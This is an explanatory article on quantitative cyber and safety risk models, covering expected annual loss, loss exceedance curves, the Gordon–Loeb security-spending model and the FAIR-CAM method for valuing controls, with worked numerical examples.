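# Quantitative risk models that link security and safety controls to losses

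## How a control enters an estimate of loss

Quantitative risk models for security and safety estimate how much harm an organisation should expect from accidents and attacks, and how far that estimate falls when the organisation adds a protective measure. Insurers, nuclear engineers and corporate security departments have used them for decades, and researchers have recently begun building them for AI systems. Most are based on multiplying how often a harmful event happens by how much harm it does.

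A *control* is anything that reduces how often a loss occurs or how large it is, such as a lock, software, a training course or a rule that two people must sign each payment. For AI models, the usual word is *safeguard*. A *loss event* is an incident that causes harm measurable in money, lives or another stated unit, so a burglar who tries a locked door and leaves has not caused one.

Organisations often choose their controls from a *control framework*, a published list of controls or of security outcomes to aim for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two of the best known, the long catalogue SP 800-53 and the shorter Cybersecurity Framework. Other frameworks include the international standard ISO 27001 and the CIS Controls, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. In *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management*, Chong, Feng and colleagues (2022)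 criticise such lists for giving little help with financial decisions. The priority codes in the edition of SP 800-53 that they discuss set an order of implementation but don't show whether a control is worth its cost. A company choosing among the CIS Controls would need to know how much loss each one removes, which Chong and colleagues regard as an open question.

### The loss equation

For deliberate attacks, the calculation usually takes this form:

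*expected annual loss = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success*

The first two terms together give the expected number of loss events per year. Fires and power cuts involve no attempts, so a single frequency replaces both terms.

A firm with a 10% chance each year of a $10 million loss has an expected annual loss of $1 million. The firm loses nothing in most years and $10 million about once a decade. The $1 million is the average annual loss per firm across a very large group of identical firms.

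Security specialists often call this quantity *annual loss expectancy*, a term from US federal guidance of the 1970s. It appears in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) and in Reed's *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*, an interim method for federal agencies. The Bureau's *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) later called it *annual loss exposure* and defined it as estimated impact in dollars times estimated frequency per year.

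Suppose now that the $1 million comes from 100 attempts a year by email, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The firm considers three controls, each of which changes a different term in the estimate. A mail filter would stop half the attempts, a login check that asks for a second proof of identity would cut the chance of success to 1 in 5,000, and a backup would reduce the cost of a success to $4 million. These figures are invented for illustration.

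| Controls in place | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.1% | $10 million | $1,000,000 |
| Mail filter | 50 | 0.1% | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Login check | 100 | 0.02% | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Backup | 100 | 0.1% | $4 million | $400,000 |
| All three | 50 | 0.02% | $4 million | $40,000 |

*Residual risk* is what remains in the last column once a control is in place. NIST's glossary defines it in much the same way, as the portion of risk left after security measures are applied.

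Where a control belongs in the equation depends on what counts as an attempt. A message filter lowers the number of attempts if an attempt is a message that reaches an employee, and lowers the chance of success if an attempt is a message that an attacker sends. Either definition works, but an analyst who enters the filter in both places counts it twice. Some controls, such as a weekly check that the backup still runs, act only through other controls. FAIR-CAM, a model of control functions, puts these in a separate class.

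The savings in the table cannot be added together. Used alone, the three controls save $500,000, $800,000 and $600,000 a year. These total $1.9 million, nearly twice the loss there was to prevent. The backup saves $600,000 if it is added first but only $60,000 if it is added last, so the loss a control prevents depends on what else is in place. The 1979 guideline gives an example with two overlapping measures. After subtracting their costs, one saves $24,000 a year alone and the other $25,000, but the pair saves $31,000, so adding the first to the second gains only $6,000. (The guideline calls the $31,000 a reduction in expected loss, but the figure makes sense only as a saving net of cost, because the second measure alone reduces expected loss by $42,000.) Under the rule for buying already in the 1974 guidelines, a measure's annual cost must be less than the reduction in expected annual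 loss that it brings about.

Federal guidance still works this way. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes a health information system with about 12,000 records. Analysts estimate a 70% chance that a known group of attackers will target the system and a 30% chance that such an attack will succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is 21%. A successful attack would cost about $1.3 million if it destroyed the data and $2.5 million if it disclosed them, so the exposure is between $273,000 and $525,000, not counting lawsuits and lost customers. A backup would reduce the loss from destroyed data but not the loss from disclosure.

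Another of NIST's examples leaves out the probability that an attack succeeds. Security leaders judge that a company's payroll system has a 60% chance of being attacked and that a successful attack would most likely cost $2 million. The risk register records the product, $1.2 million, which treats every attack as a success. Several of the company's critical systems lack multi-factor authentication, the kind of login check in the table above. Such a check would lower the probability of success, but the calculation doesn't include that probability.

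### What the average leaves out

Three firms can have the same expected annual loss of $1 million but face different risks. One loses $100,000 ten times every year, another has a 10% yearly chance of losing $10 million, and the third has a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million. The first can treat its losses as a running cost, but the third may not survive a $100 million loss.

A *loss exceedance curve* shows this difference. For each amount of money on the horizontal axis, it gives the probability that a year's losses will exceed that amount. At $5 million, the curve is at zero for the firm with small regular losses, 10% for the firm that may lose $10 million, and 1% for the firm that may lose $100 million. At $50 million, only the last firm's curve is above zero. Insurers also draw a version for single events, which *Do actuaries dream of cyber cats*, by the insurance broker Gallagher,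 defines as the chance that one occurrence causes a loss of a given size or more in the next 12 months. The two versions differ when several medium-sized losses fall in the same year, and people in cyber insurance still dispute what counts as one occurrence.

A rare, very large loss can add little to the average even when the analyst has listed it. In a table of fire losses, the National Bureau of Standards gave a minor fire in the computer area a yearly probability of 0.10 and a cost of $97,000, and a major fire in the building a probability of 0.05 and a cost of $137,000. A fire that destroyed the whole facility had a probability of 0.0005, or once in 2,000 years, and a cost of about $6.7 million. The expected annual loss is $9,700 for the minor fire, $6,850 for the major fire and $3,342 for the fire that destroys the facility, so a manager who ranked the threats by expected loss would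 put the most destructive one last.

The curve also shows the difference between two kinds of control that can reduce the average loss by the same amount. The firm in the earlier example has a 10% chance of a $10 million loss each year. A control that halves the size of every loss leaves a 10% chance of losing $5 million, while one that halves the chance of a loss leaves a 5% chance of losing $10 million. Either control reduces the expected annual loss to $500,000. But if the firm has $6 million in reserve, it can cover any loss under the first control, while under the second it still has a 5% chance each year of a loss it cannot cover. On the chart, the first control moves the curve to the left and the second lowers it. Chong and colleagues cite economics research on how decision-makers choose between the two; the choice depends partly on their attitude to risk and on whether they can save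 against the loss.

A study that compares loss amounts only among firms that had a loss will show no benefit from a control that only makes loss-free years more common. A control may even appear harmful in such a study. For example, a filter that stops crude attacks but lets clever ones through can raise the average cost of the remaining incidents.

Real cases rarely have one possible loss and one known probability, so analysts produce the curve by *Monte Carlo simulation*. An analyst might believe that the firm will face between 50 and 200 attempts a year, that between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 of them will succeed, and that a success will cost between $1 million and $40 million, with smaller losses more likely. The computer draws a number of attempts and a success rate from those ranges, randomly determines which attempts succeed, draws a cost for each success and adds up the costs for the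 year. It repeats this for perhaps 10,000 simulated years. If 300 of them end with losses above $20 million, the curve passes through 3% at $20 million. To estimate the effect of a control, the analyst changes the inputs that the control affects and runs the simulation again.

*Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* (Mullins) reproduces such a model by Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen. The model compares the curves with and without mitigation to a third curve for the risk that the organisation will tolerate. Another common output is *value at risk*, a single point on the curve that gives the loss with only a small, stated probability of being exceeded in a year. *A system to calculate Cyber Value-at-Risk* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2021) applies this measure to the risk that remains after a firm has deployed its controls.

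Monte Carlo simulation carries the analyst's uncertainty through to the result, whereas a single best guess drops it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a way to compensate for scarce data. It does so only in that limited sense, because 10,000 simulated years contain no more information about the world than the ranges the analyst entered.

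### Two controls against the same attack

Firms rarely rely on one control, and the chance that several controls all fail depends on whether they tend to fail together. Two failures are *independent* when the failure of one control doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If each of two controls fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. If the second fails whenever the first does, both fail one time in ten and the second control adds no protection. If the second fails in half of the cases where the first fails, both fail one time in twenty. Each control has the same 10% failure rate in all three cases, so an analyst can't determine which case applies by testing the controls separately.

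The most obvious source of dependence is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause, such as a power cut, disables several controls at once. But failures can also be dependent when the controls share no parts. For example, if 90% of attempts come from unskilled attackers, who get past each of two controls 5% of the time, and 10% come from skilled attackers, who get past each 55% of the time, then each control fails in 10% of attempts overall. The two controls fail independently for any one attacker, but across all attempts they both fail 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall failure rates. Skilled attackers cause nearly all of these double failures.

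Attempts can depend on one another too. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing. An attacker whose first 100 messages fail will design the next one differently. A model that gives every message the same, independent chance of success therefore underestimates the chance that one eventually gets through. The loss equation above does this unless the analyst lets the probability of success change over time.

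A *Bayesian network* can represent such links. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which each event's probability depends on the events leading into it. In the example with two kinds of attacker, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to the failure of each control, and from the two failures to the breach. For each event, somebody has to supply a probability for every combination of the events leading into it, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of those events.

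### Prediction, association and cause

When an analyst lowers the success rate in a model from 0.1% to 0.02%, the arithmetic makes the expected loss fall by four fifths, whether or not the login check works. Any evidence that it works must come from the analyst's basis for choosing 0.02%, which is sometimes little more than judgement. The National Bureau of Standards first estimated fraud through tampering with three payment programs at $155,000 a year, found the result improbable, revised its assumptions and arrived at $20,000. A control that halved the fraud would have been worth $77,500 a year under the first estimate and $10,000 under the second.

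NIST recommends comparing forecasts with actual losses over time, and remarks that this is common in finance but rare in cybersecurity. A single firm would learn slowly this way. A firm with a 10% chance of a loss each year has about a 35% chance of going ten years without one. If a control halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 60%. Ten years without a loss is therefore weak evidence that the control reduced the risk, and a useful test needs many firms.

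Records of controls and losses across many firms can establish, without any model, whether firms that have the control lose less than those that do not. Such a difference is an *association*, and it does not show that the control caused the lower losses. The usual obstacle to that conclusion is *confounding*, in which a third factor produces both the control and the low losses.

A control that has no effect can appear to prevent breaches if firms with capable security teams are more likely to buy it. Suppose that half of 1,000 firms have a capable security team and a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the other half have no such team and a 10% chance. Of the 500 capable firms, 400 have bought the control, as have 100 of the others. The expected number of breaches per year is then 18 among the 500 buyers (3.6%) and 42 among the 500 firms without the control (8.4%). Comparing these rates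 would suggest that the control prevents more than half of breaches.

Comparing capable firms only with other capable firms would reveal the error, since their rate is 2% with or without the control. That requires a measure of capability, which a questionnaire about installed products does not provide. Assigning the control at random is a stronger remedy because it tends to spread capable teams evenly across both groups, even if no one has measured capability. Confounding can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Firms that expect to attract attackers may buy more controls as a result, which can make a useful control look worthless or even harmful when firms are compared.

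## The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending

Under the 1974 federal rule, a control is worth buying if it costs less per year than the loss it prevents. That rule applies to one purchase at a time and does not set a total budget. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland treated all new security spending as a single sum, *z*, and worked out how large it should be. They found that, under certain assumptions, a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. In an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2022), published by his business school, Gordon recalls that the US Better Business Bureau recommended the model to small businesses.

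### The breach function

The model covers one threat to one body of information, such as a customer list or a website, over a single period. The *vulnerability*, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds against the firm's existing security. *L* is the probability of an attack multiplied by the cost of a successful one. For example, a 50% chance of an attack that would cost $20 million if it succeeded gives an *L* of $10 million. The expected loss before any new spending is therefore *vL*.

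The Gordon–Loeb model holds the threat and the cost of a breach fixed, so new spending can lower only the probability that an attack succeeds. The model therefore leaves out backups, which make a breach cheaper.

The *breach function*, *S(z, v)*, gives the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent *z*. It must meet three assumptions:

- Information that was never vulnerable stays safe at any level of spending: *S(z, 0) = 0*.
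- Without new spending, the vulnerability stays as it was: *S(0, v) = v*.
- Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money, the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes. In calculus terms, the first derivative of *S* with respect to *z* is negative, the second is positive, and both are continuous.

The last assumption is known as diminishing returns. It also takes for granted that security spending works.

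Many curves meet these conditions. Gordon and Loeb worked with two families of them:

*Class I: S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1*

*Class II: S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0*

The constants α and β express how much security a dollar buys. In class I, a given sum cuts the probability of a breach by the same percentage whatever the initial vulnerability. In class II, the percentage shrinks as the vulnerability grows, and close to *v* = 1 spending has almost no effect on the probability. Gordon and Loeb's example of such high vulnerability is a firm's plan to sell one of its businesses. The plan may be known to so many people that monitoring them all would be very expensive and still not keep it secret.

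### The best amount to spend

The benefit of spending *z* is the fall in expected loss, and the net benefit is that fall minus the money spent:

*net benefit = (v − S(z, v))L − z*

The net benefit is largest where its derivative with respect to *z* is zero, which gives

*−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1*

The left side is the loss that one more dollar would prevent, and the right side is that dollar. The firm should spend until the next dollar prevents one dollar of loss, because returns diminish and every dollar after that prevents less than it costs. If the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing.

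A firm with *v* = 0.1 and *L* = $10 million has an expected loss of $1 million. If its breach function is *S = v / (αz + 1)* with α = 0.00001 per dollar, which is class I with β = 1, then spending *z* lowers the expected loss to $1,000,000 / (αz + 1), and the next dollar reduces it by 10 / (αz + 1)² dollars. That reduction equals one dollar when αz + 1 = √10 ≈ 3.162, so the best amount to spend is $216,228.

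| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus remaining loss | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $2.50 |
| $200,000 | 3.33% | $333,333 | $533,333 | $1.11 |
| $216,228 | 3.16% | $316,228 | $532,456 | $1.00 |
| $300,000 | 2.5% | $250,000 | $550,000 | $0.63 |
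| $900,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $0.10 |

The best budget, $216,228, leaves nearly a third of the original expected loss in place. Spending another $10,000 would prevent only $9,694 more of the expected loss. A firm that spent $900,000 would remove 90% of its expected loss but be no better off, on average, than if it had spent nothing.

With the class I curve in the example, the firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below 1%, and more as vulnerability rises above that. In class II, the best amount rises with vulnerability and then falls back to zero. For a class II curve with α = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, Gordon and Loeb calculate that spending is worthwhile only when vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. They conclude that a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information than its most vulnerable information.

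### Where the 37% comes from

For both classes, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than *vL*/e, or about 37% of the expected loss, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. In the example this limit is about $368,000, well above the $216,000 that the firm should spend. For most curves in the two classes, the best amount is far below the limit. When β = 1, the firm should never spend more than 25% of its expected loss, and this maximum approaches 37% only as β becomes very large. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions.

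Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that the best amount to spend can exceed Gordon and Loeb's limit of 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. It used the curve *S = v(1 − z/b)^k*, which falls to zero when spending reaches *b* and stays there. If *k* is just above 2 and *b* is close to the expected loss, the firm should spend almost 50% of that loss. The original assumptions rule out complete security at a finite price, so Willemson changed the far end of the curve to approach zero without reaching it. This does not affect the best amount to spend, which lies below the part that changed.

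When *k* is close to 1, the curve is nearly a straight line. Each dollar then prevents almost as much loss as the one before, so a firm that gains from the first dollar may gain from nearly all the others. The best amount to spend can therefore approach 100% of the expected loss. Willemson reached this result by dropping the requirement that the second derivative be continuous. (That change would seem to be unnecessary if the far end of the curve were replaced again, because the break is at *b*.) He credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, whose curves depart further from the original assumptions. On Hausken's logistic curve, the first dollars prevent little loss, and returns rise before they diminish.

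Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the limit holds whenever *S* is *log-convex* in spending, which means that the percentage by which each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability never rises. This condition is stricter than diminishing returns. For example, on Willemson's curve with *k* = 2 and both *b* and the initial expected loss at $1 million, the first $100,000 reduces the expected loss from $1 million to $810,000, and the ninth reduces it from $40,000 to $10,000. Returns diminish, since the saving falls from $190,000 to $30,000, but the curve is not log-convex because the percentage cut rises from 19% to 75%.

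The proof is short. Let *z\** be the best amount to spend and *R* the expected loss that remains after spending it. At that point the next dollar prevents one dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. Under log-convexity every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that fraction, so the original loss *vL* was at least *R* × e^(*z\**/*R*). Rearranging gives

*z\*/vL ≤ (z\*/R) × e^(−z\*/R)*

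The right side has the form *x* × e^(−*x*), which is never greater than 1/e.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose a firm chooses from a list of protections, each of which multiplies the probability of a breach by its own factor. The firm would first buy the protections with the largest percentage cut per dollar, so each later dollar would reduce the probability by a smaller percentage. The argument holds only if the protections work independently and the firm can buy a fraction of each.

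Real controls often break both requirements because some controls need each other. An alarm, for example, achieves little until the firm also pays for a guard to answer it, so the percentage cut per dollar rises with spending. Overlap between controls need not threaten the limit, since it tends to make later purchases even less useful.

Controls also tend to come in whole units with a minimum price. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result depends on there being no new fixed costs. If the firm in the example had to pay $200,000 before any further dollar had an effect, its best total spending would be $416,228, or 42% of its expected loss. That spending would still bring a net benefit of about $268,000.

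The model also assumes that attackers don't react to what the firm spends. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also invests rationally. The defender may then do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss from a breach, and the original model's optimal spending is too low for many starting levels of vulnerability.

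Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average outcome. They exclude catastrophic losses for this reason, and note that a risk-averse firm would spend more. The 37% limit is therefore a poor guide for the firm in the previous section that has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million and may not survive that loss.

### Attempts to estimate the breach function

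A firm needs its own breach function to get a budget from the model, and one observation is not enough to determine which curve to use. If the firm in the example knows only that spending $100,000 would halve its chance of a breach, the class I curve in the table and a class II curve fit equally well. The class I curve gives a budget of $216,000 and leaves $316,000 of expected loss. On the class II curve, every further $100,000 halves the chance again, so the firm should spend about $279,000, which would leave about $144,000 of expected loss.

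In *An Overview of Security Breach Probability Models*, Mazzoccoli and Naldi (2022) found many other curve shapes in the literature, including linear, concave, convex and mixed ones. Willemson saw no reason to assume that any curve in Gordon and Loeb's two classes describes a real case.

Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura tested the two classes in 2005 with data from Japanese firms on email viruses. They compared the probability of a breach at two levels of spending. In class I the ratio between those probabilities is the same at every initial vulnerability, while in class II it varies, so data on enough firms could in principle separate the two. They found that class II fitted better. Willemson (2010), in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers this weak support for class II, because curves they did not test might fit better still and several different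 breach functions can produce the same ratio. He also doubts that class II can be right as it stands, because when the initial vulnerability *v* is 1, no amount of spending lowers the probability of a breach.

Naldi and Flamini (2017), in *Calibration of the Gordon-Loeb Models for the Probability of Security Breaches*, call estimating the parameters "an elusive issue". They use least squares to fit the parameters to a record of security spending and breach losses. One firm's record would contain few losses, and pooling many firms would bring back the problem of confounding, since firms may spend more just after a breach.

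Later work has mostly built on the model without solving this problem. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a planning tool that uses the model, lists the difficulty of estimating parameters for real situations among its limits. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues let the firm adjust its spending over time. In their model, each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while, and security decays as technology ages. In their simulations, a firm that responds to clusters of attacks does better than one with a fixed plan. But they still take the breach function from the 2002 assumptions, and they treat the size of losses as independent of the timing of attacks. They consider this independence assumption restrictive, but make it partly because there is too little public data on losses to model the link.

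### Which controls the money buys

The model's only measure of security is the sum spent. It therefore assigns the same probability of a breach whether a firm spends $216,000 on a login check and staff training or on a firewall that duplicates one it already owns. The firm cannot use the model to decide which controls to buy, or to work out how the effect of one depends on the others. The model also does not cover spending that protects several bodies of information with related risks, a gap that Gordon and Loeb point out.

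Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods. It can make firewalls, detection software and human analysts more effective, but it doesn't stop breaches by itself, so a dollar spent on it is worth little to a firm that has none of these defenses. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) uses a different kind of model because of such interactions.

Lelarge allows for separate controls when he derives the breach function, by assuming that the firm always picks the combination that most lowers the probability of a breach for its budget. To find that combination, a firm would need to know each control's cost and effect, and whether the effects really multiply.

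## FAIR-CAM: measuring what each control does

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating cyber losses in money. Unlike the Gordon–Loeb model, it breaks the loss equation into smaller terms that individual controls can change. Jack Jones created FAIR and made it an open model so that other specialists could check and improve it. Banks came to use it more than any other approach to quantifying cyber threats, according to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net. In FAIR,

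*expected annual loss = contact frequency × probability of action × susceptibility × loss magnitude*

*Contact frequency* is the number of times a year that a threat, such as a criminal, a careless employee or a flood, reaches something of value. *Probability of action* is the chance that the threat then does something potentially harmful, and *susceptibility* is the chance that the action causes a loss. *Loss magnitude* is the average loss per event. Contact frequency multiplied by probability of action gives the attempts per year in the earlier loss equation. An analyst with good records of past losses can skip the first three terms and estimate the yearly number of losses directly.

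In *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management*, Goyal, Sanna and Tucker (2025) acknowledge that the original FAIR left analysts to estimate for themselves how much controls lower susceptibility. All three work for the FAIR Institute, which maintains the method. To fill this gap, the institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM™)* (2025) sets out how controls act on each term and on one another. Version 1.0 of this standard contains no worked calculations, but the institute's earlier introduction, *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* (2023), does.

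### Three kinds of control

FAIR-CAM separates a control from its *functions*, the ways it affects loss. A guard dog is one control with several functions. It notices intruders, tells them apart from residents and discourages them from entering. The standard groups all functions into three domains.

*Loss event controls* directly change how often losses occur or how large they are. They have nine functions, each with its own unit of measurement.

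| Function | What it does | Example | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Keeps threats away from the asset | Network firewall | % fewer contacts |
| Deterrence | Discourages harmful action after contact | Legal notices | % lower chance of action |
| Resistance | Stops a harmful action from causing a loss | Encryption | % chance of resisting |
| Visibility | Records evidence of suspicious activity | System logs | % chance that the evidence exists |
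| Monitoring | Reviews the evidence | Staff who read the logs | Time between reviews |
| Recognition | Tells harmful activity from normal activity | Malware signatures | % chance of telling them apart |
| Event termination | Ends the harmful activity | Incident response | Time from recognition to control |
| Resilience | Maintains or restores operations | Backups | Time in degraded operation |
| Loss reduction | Lowers the final cost | Insurance | Money |

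Avoidance lowers contact frequency, deterrence lowers the probability of action, and resistance lowers susceptibility. The other six functions lower loss magnitude.

*Variance management controls* keep other controls working as intended. A control is *variant* when it performs worse than intended, as when antivirus software is out of date or a former employee can still log in. Firms can prevent variance by making fewer changes to their systems or by testing each change before release. Audits and scans can find variance, but they help only if someone then corrects it, for example by patching or reconfiguring. Some variance comes from outside the firm, as when a new attack method weakens a control that nobody has changed.

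*Decision support controls* improve people's decisions about all the other controls. They include policies, training, inventories of equipment and risk analysis itself. The standard describes a firm whose managers often fail to withdraw access rights when staff leave. The managers know the policy, have had training and have a simple web tool for the task, but their formal objectives cover only revenue and costs. If the firm adds this task to their objectives, managers should withdraw access more reliably, and fewer former employees will be able to misuse it.

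The FAIR Institute concedes that decision support controls are the hardest to value. One policy may affect many other controls and, through them, many kinds of loss. Few firms have collected data on these effects.

### How functions depend on one another

Avoidance, deterrence and resistance have a logical OR relationship, meaning that any one of them can prevent a loss. If an address filter keeps out 80% of attackers and a login check stops 90% of the rest, 2% get through. The 90% must be measured against attackers who got past the filter, since they may be more skilled than average.

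Detection requires visibility, monitoring and recognition together (a logical AND). A firm detects nothing if it keeps logs but never reads them, or if its staff read the logs but cannot tell an attack from normal use. Detection must also come early enough to limit the damage. The Institute therefore defines *event velocity* as the time from the first compromise until the maximum loss is certain.

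Suppose an intruder needs nine days to do the maximum damage and the firm needs two days to remove an intruder it has recognised. Staff must then review the logs within seven days of the break-in. The logs contain the necessary evidence for 90% of intrusions, and staff who see that evidence recognise the attack 60% of the time. With weekly reviews, the firm stops 54% of intrusions in time. With a review every 30 days, staff check the logs soon enough for only 7 in 30 intrusions, and the share stopped in time falls to about 13%. Perfect logs would raise that to just 14%, because most reviews would still come too late.

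The standard calls the relation between the three response functions a "weak" AND. A firm with poor backups responds less well to an attack, but it can still remove the intruder and claim on its insurance.

In other cases, one control only improves another. Training employees to spot fraudulent email does not stop any messages by itself, but it can make the employees better at resisting them. An analyst would overstate the protection by giving the training and the employees separate success rates and combining them as if they were two barriers.

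Controls may also have to work together to perform a single function, and FAIR-CAM calls such a group a *control set*. A backup, for example, is useless without recovery procedures and machines on which to restore the data. In the earlier example, the backup would reduce the cost of a successful attack from $10 million to $4 million only if the firm also had these.

### Capability, coverage and reliability

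The 2025 standard uses three attributes to measure how well a control works. *Capability* is how well the control performs when working as designed. *Coverage* is the share of systems or threats to which it applies. *Reliability* is the likelihood that it works when the firm needs it. An antivirus program might detect 95% of malware but run on only 80% of laptops and be out of date one day in ten.

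The standard gives no formula for combining the three. Multiplying them would give the antivirus program an overall success rate of about 68%, which is reasonable if each piece of malware reaches one random laptop on a random day, but too high if an attacker searches for the unprotected machines. The Institute's overview warns against the same error with login checks. If half of a firm's systems lack the check, an attacker who probes many of them is almost certain to find one without it, so the firm's susceptibility is well above 50%.

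For reliability alone, the overview does give a formula:

*reliability = (1 − VF/365)^VD*

*Variance frequency* (VF) is the number of times a year the control becomes variant, and *variance duration* (VD) is the average number of days it stays that way. The chance that a fault begins on any given day is approximately VF/365. The control is working today if no fault began during the last VD days, so the formula raises the daily chance of no fault, 1 − VF/365, to the power VD. A control that fails once a year for 36 days is about 91% reliable. If the firm repairs it in 7 days instead, reliability rises to about 98%.

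The formula allows a new fault to begin while an old one is still present. If faults never overlap, the share of working time is 1 − VF × VD/365. The two calculations agree closely when faults are rare and short. But with four 90-day faults a year, the formula gives a reliability of 37%, while the calculation without overlap gives about 1%, or five working days a year.

*Operational efficacy* is how well the control performs on average, including when it is variant. For a control that either works fully or fails completely, the overview multiplies its efficacy when working by its reliability. Most controls still have some effect when variant, and the overview describes the formula for those as much more complex but doesn't give it.

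### The firewall example

The overview's main example concerns a company with a valuable web application that holds customer data. Criminals might exploit a flaw in the application's code to steal the data, at a cost of $10 million. The company puts the chance of this at 10% a year, so its expected annual loss is $1 million. It is considering a *web application firewall*, which inspects traffic to the application and blocks recognisable attacks. (The figures are illustrative.)

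The overview treats the firewall as stopping every attack when it works and none when it is misconfigured or out of date. The company manages such products badly, so the firewall becomes variant twice a year (VF = 2). Staff check it every 90 days and correct any fault at once. A fault that begins at a random time between checks lasts 45 days on average (VD = 45). The reliability is therefore

*(1 − 2/365)^45 ≈ 0.781*

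The firewall fails on about 21.9% of days. It reduces the yearly chance of a loss from 10% to 10% × 21.9%, or about 2.2%, and prevents about $781,000 of expected loss a year. The overview rounds these figures to 2% and $800,000. If the two faults never overlapped, the firewall would be variant for 90 days a year and would prevent about $753,000.

The example's estimate of variance duration assumes one check every 90 days, but the next step contradicts this by referring to weekly testing that limits any fault to seven days. With weekly tests, the average fault would last 3.5 days, reliability would be about 98.1%, and the firewall would prevent about $981,000 in losses a year. That is $200,000 more than with a check every 90 days. FAIR-CAM can use this difference to put a value on a variance management control, even though the control stops no attack itself.

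Both results depend on the assumption that a working firewall stops every attack. According to the overview, real firewalls do less well against highly sophisticated attackers. If a working firewall stopped 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it would prevent about $625,000 in losses a year with checks every 90 days.

The calculation also assumes that the firewall is no more likely to fail when the application is flawed than when it is sound. The overview lists new attack methods among the causes of flaws in the application, and a new method may get past an outdated firewall too. An overworked team might also neglect both. Nuclear engineers would call either case a common-cause failure. If the firewall is variant in half of the cases where an attack would get past the application, the yearly chance of a loss is 5% and the firewall prevents $500,000 in losses. Its overall reliability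 can still be 78%, because it may be variant less often when the application is sound.

| Case | Chance that the firewall fails when needed | Yearly chance of a loss | Expected annual loss | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firewall | – | 10% | $1,000,000 | – |
| Checks every 90 days | 21.9% | 2.2% | $219,000 | $781,000 |
| Weekly checks | 1.9% | 0.2% | $19,000 | $981,000 |
| Checks every 90 days, faults tend to coincide | 50% | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

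This problem can occur even when a control is highly reliable. A firewall that is out of date for one week a year is 98% reliable, but it prevents nothing if the application is flawed only during that same week.

*Control Physiology* (2026) reports such an effect in a computer simulation of ransomware in a hospital. Over 1,000 runs, the efficacy of controls differed by about 17% from the value given by FAIR-CAM's formula, because changes outside the hospital weakened several controls together. The difference disappeared when faults arose only inside the hospital. The simulation also limited the repair budget, which the formula leaves out. When the budget fell below a threshold of 5 to 10 engineer-hours a month, faults accumulated faster than staff could repair them, and the expected loss rose to about 2.8 times its previous level. These results follow from the rules of the simulation, and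 a real hospital might have a different threshold or none.

Persistent attackers are a further problem because the reliability formula gives the chance that the firewall works on one random day. Suppose the application stays flawed for 30 days and an attacker tries every day. The firewall must then work on all 30 days. With 90-day checks, this means no fault can begin during those 30 days or in roughly the six weeks before them, and the chance of that is about 67%. With weekly checks, the chance that the firewall works on all 30 days is about 84%, well below the 98% for a single day. The overview notes that systems under frequent attack can tolerate less variance, but its example does not adjust for this.

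### From framework scores to quantities

Most firms have already assessed their controls against a framework, and those assessments would be a convenient source of inputs for FAIR-CAM. A group of volunteers led by Jones set out to link the items in the main frameworks to FAIR-CAM's functions. In the FAIR Institute's *Mapping FAIR-CAM to Cybersecurity Frameworks*, an account of a 2022 conference session, one volunteer describes "slogging through hundreds of controls" to interpret how each affects risk. The Institute released its first mapping, for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, in December 2023, according to its *Mapping the CIS Controls to FAIR-CAM for Risk-Based Compliance*. The mapping covers version 1.1 of the framework.

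Vague wording is one obstacle. The full text of NIST item PR.AC-3 is "Remote access is managed." A firm could satisfy it by blocking most remote connections (avoidance), demanding a stronger login (resistance), or reviewing who has access (variance management). Each would affect losses differently, and compliance alone does not show which the firm has done.

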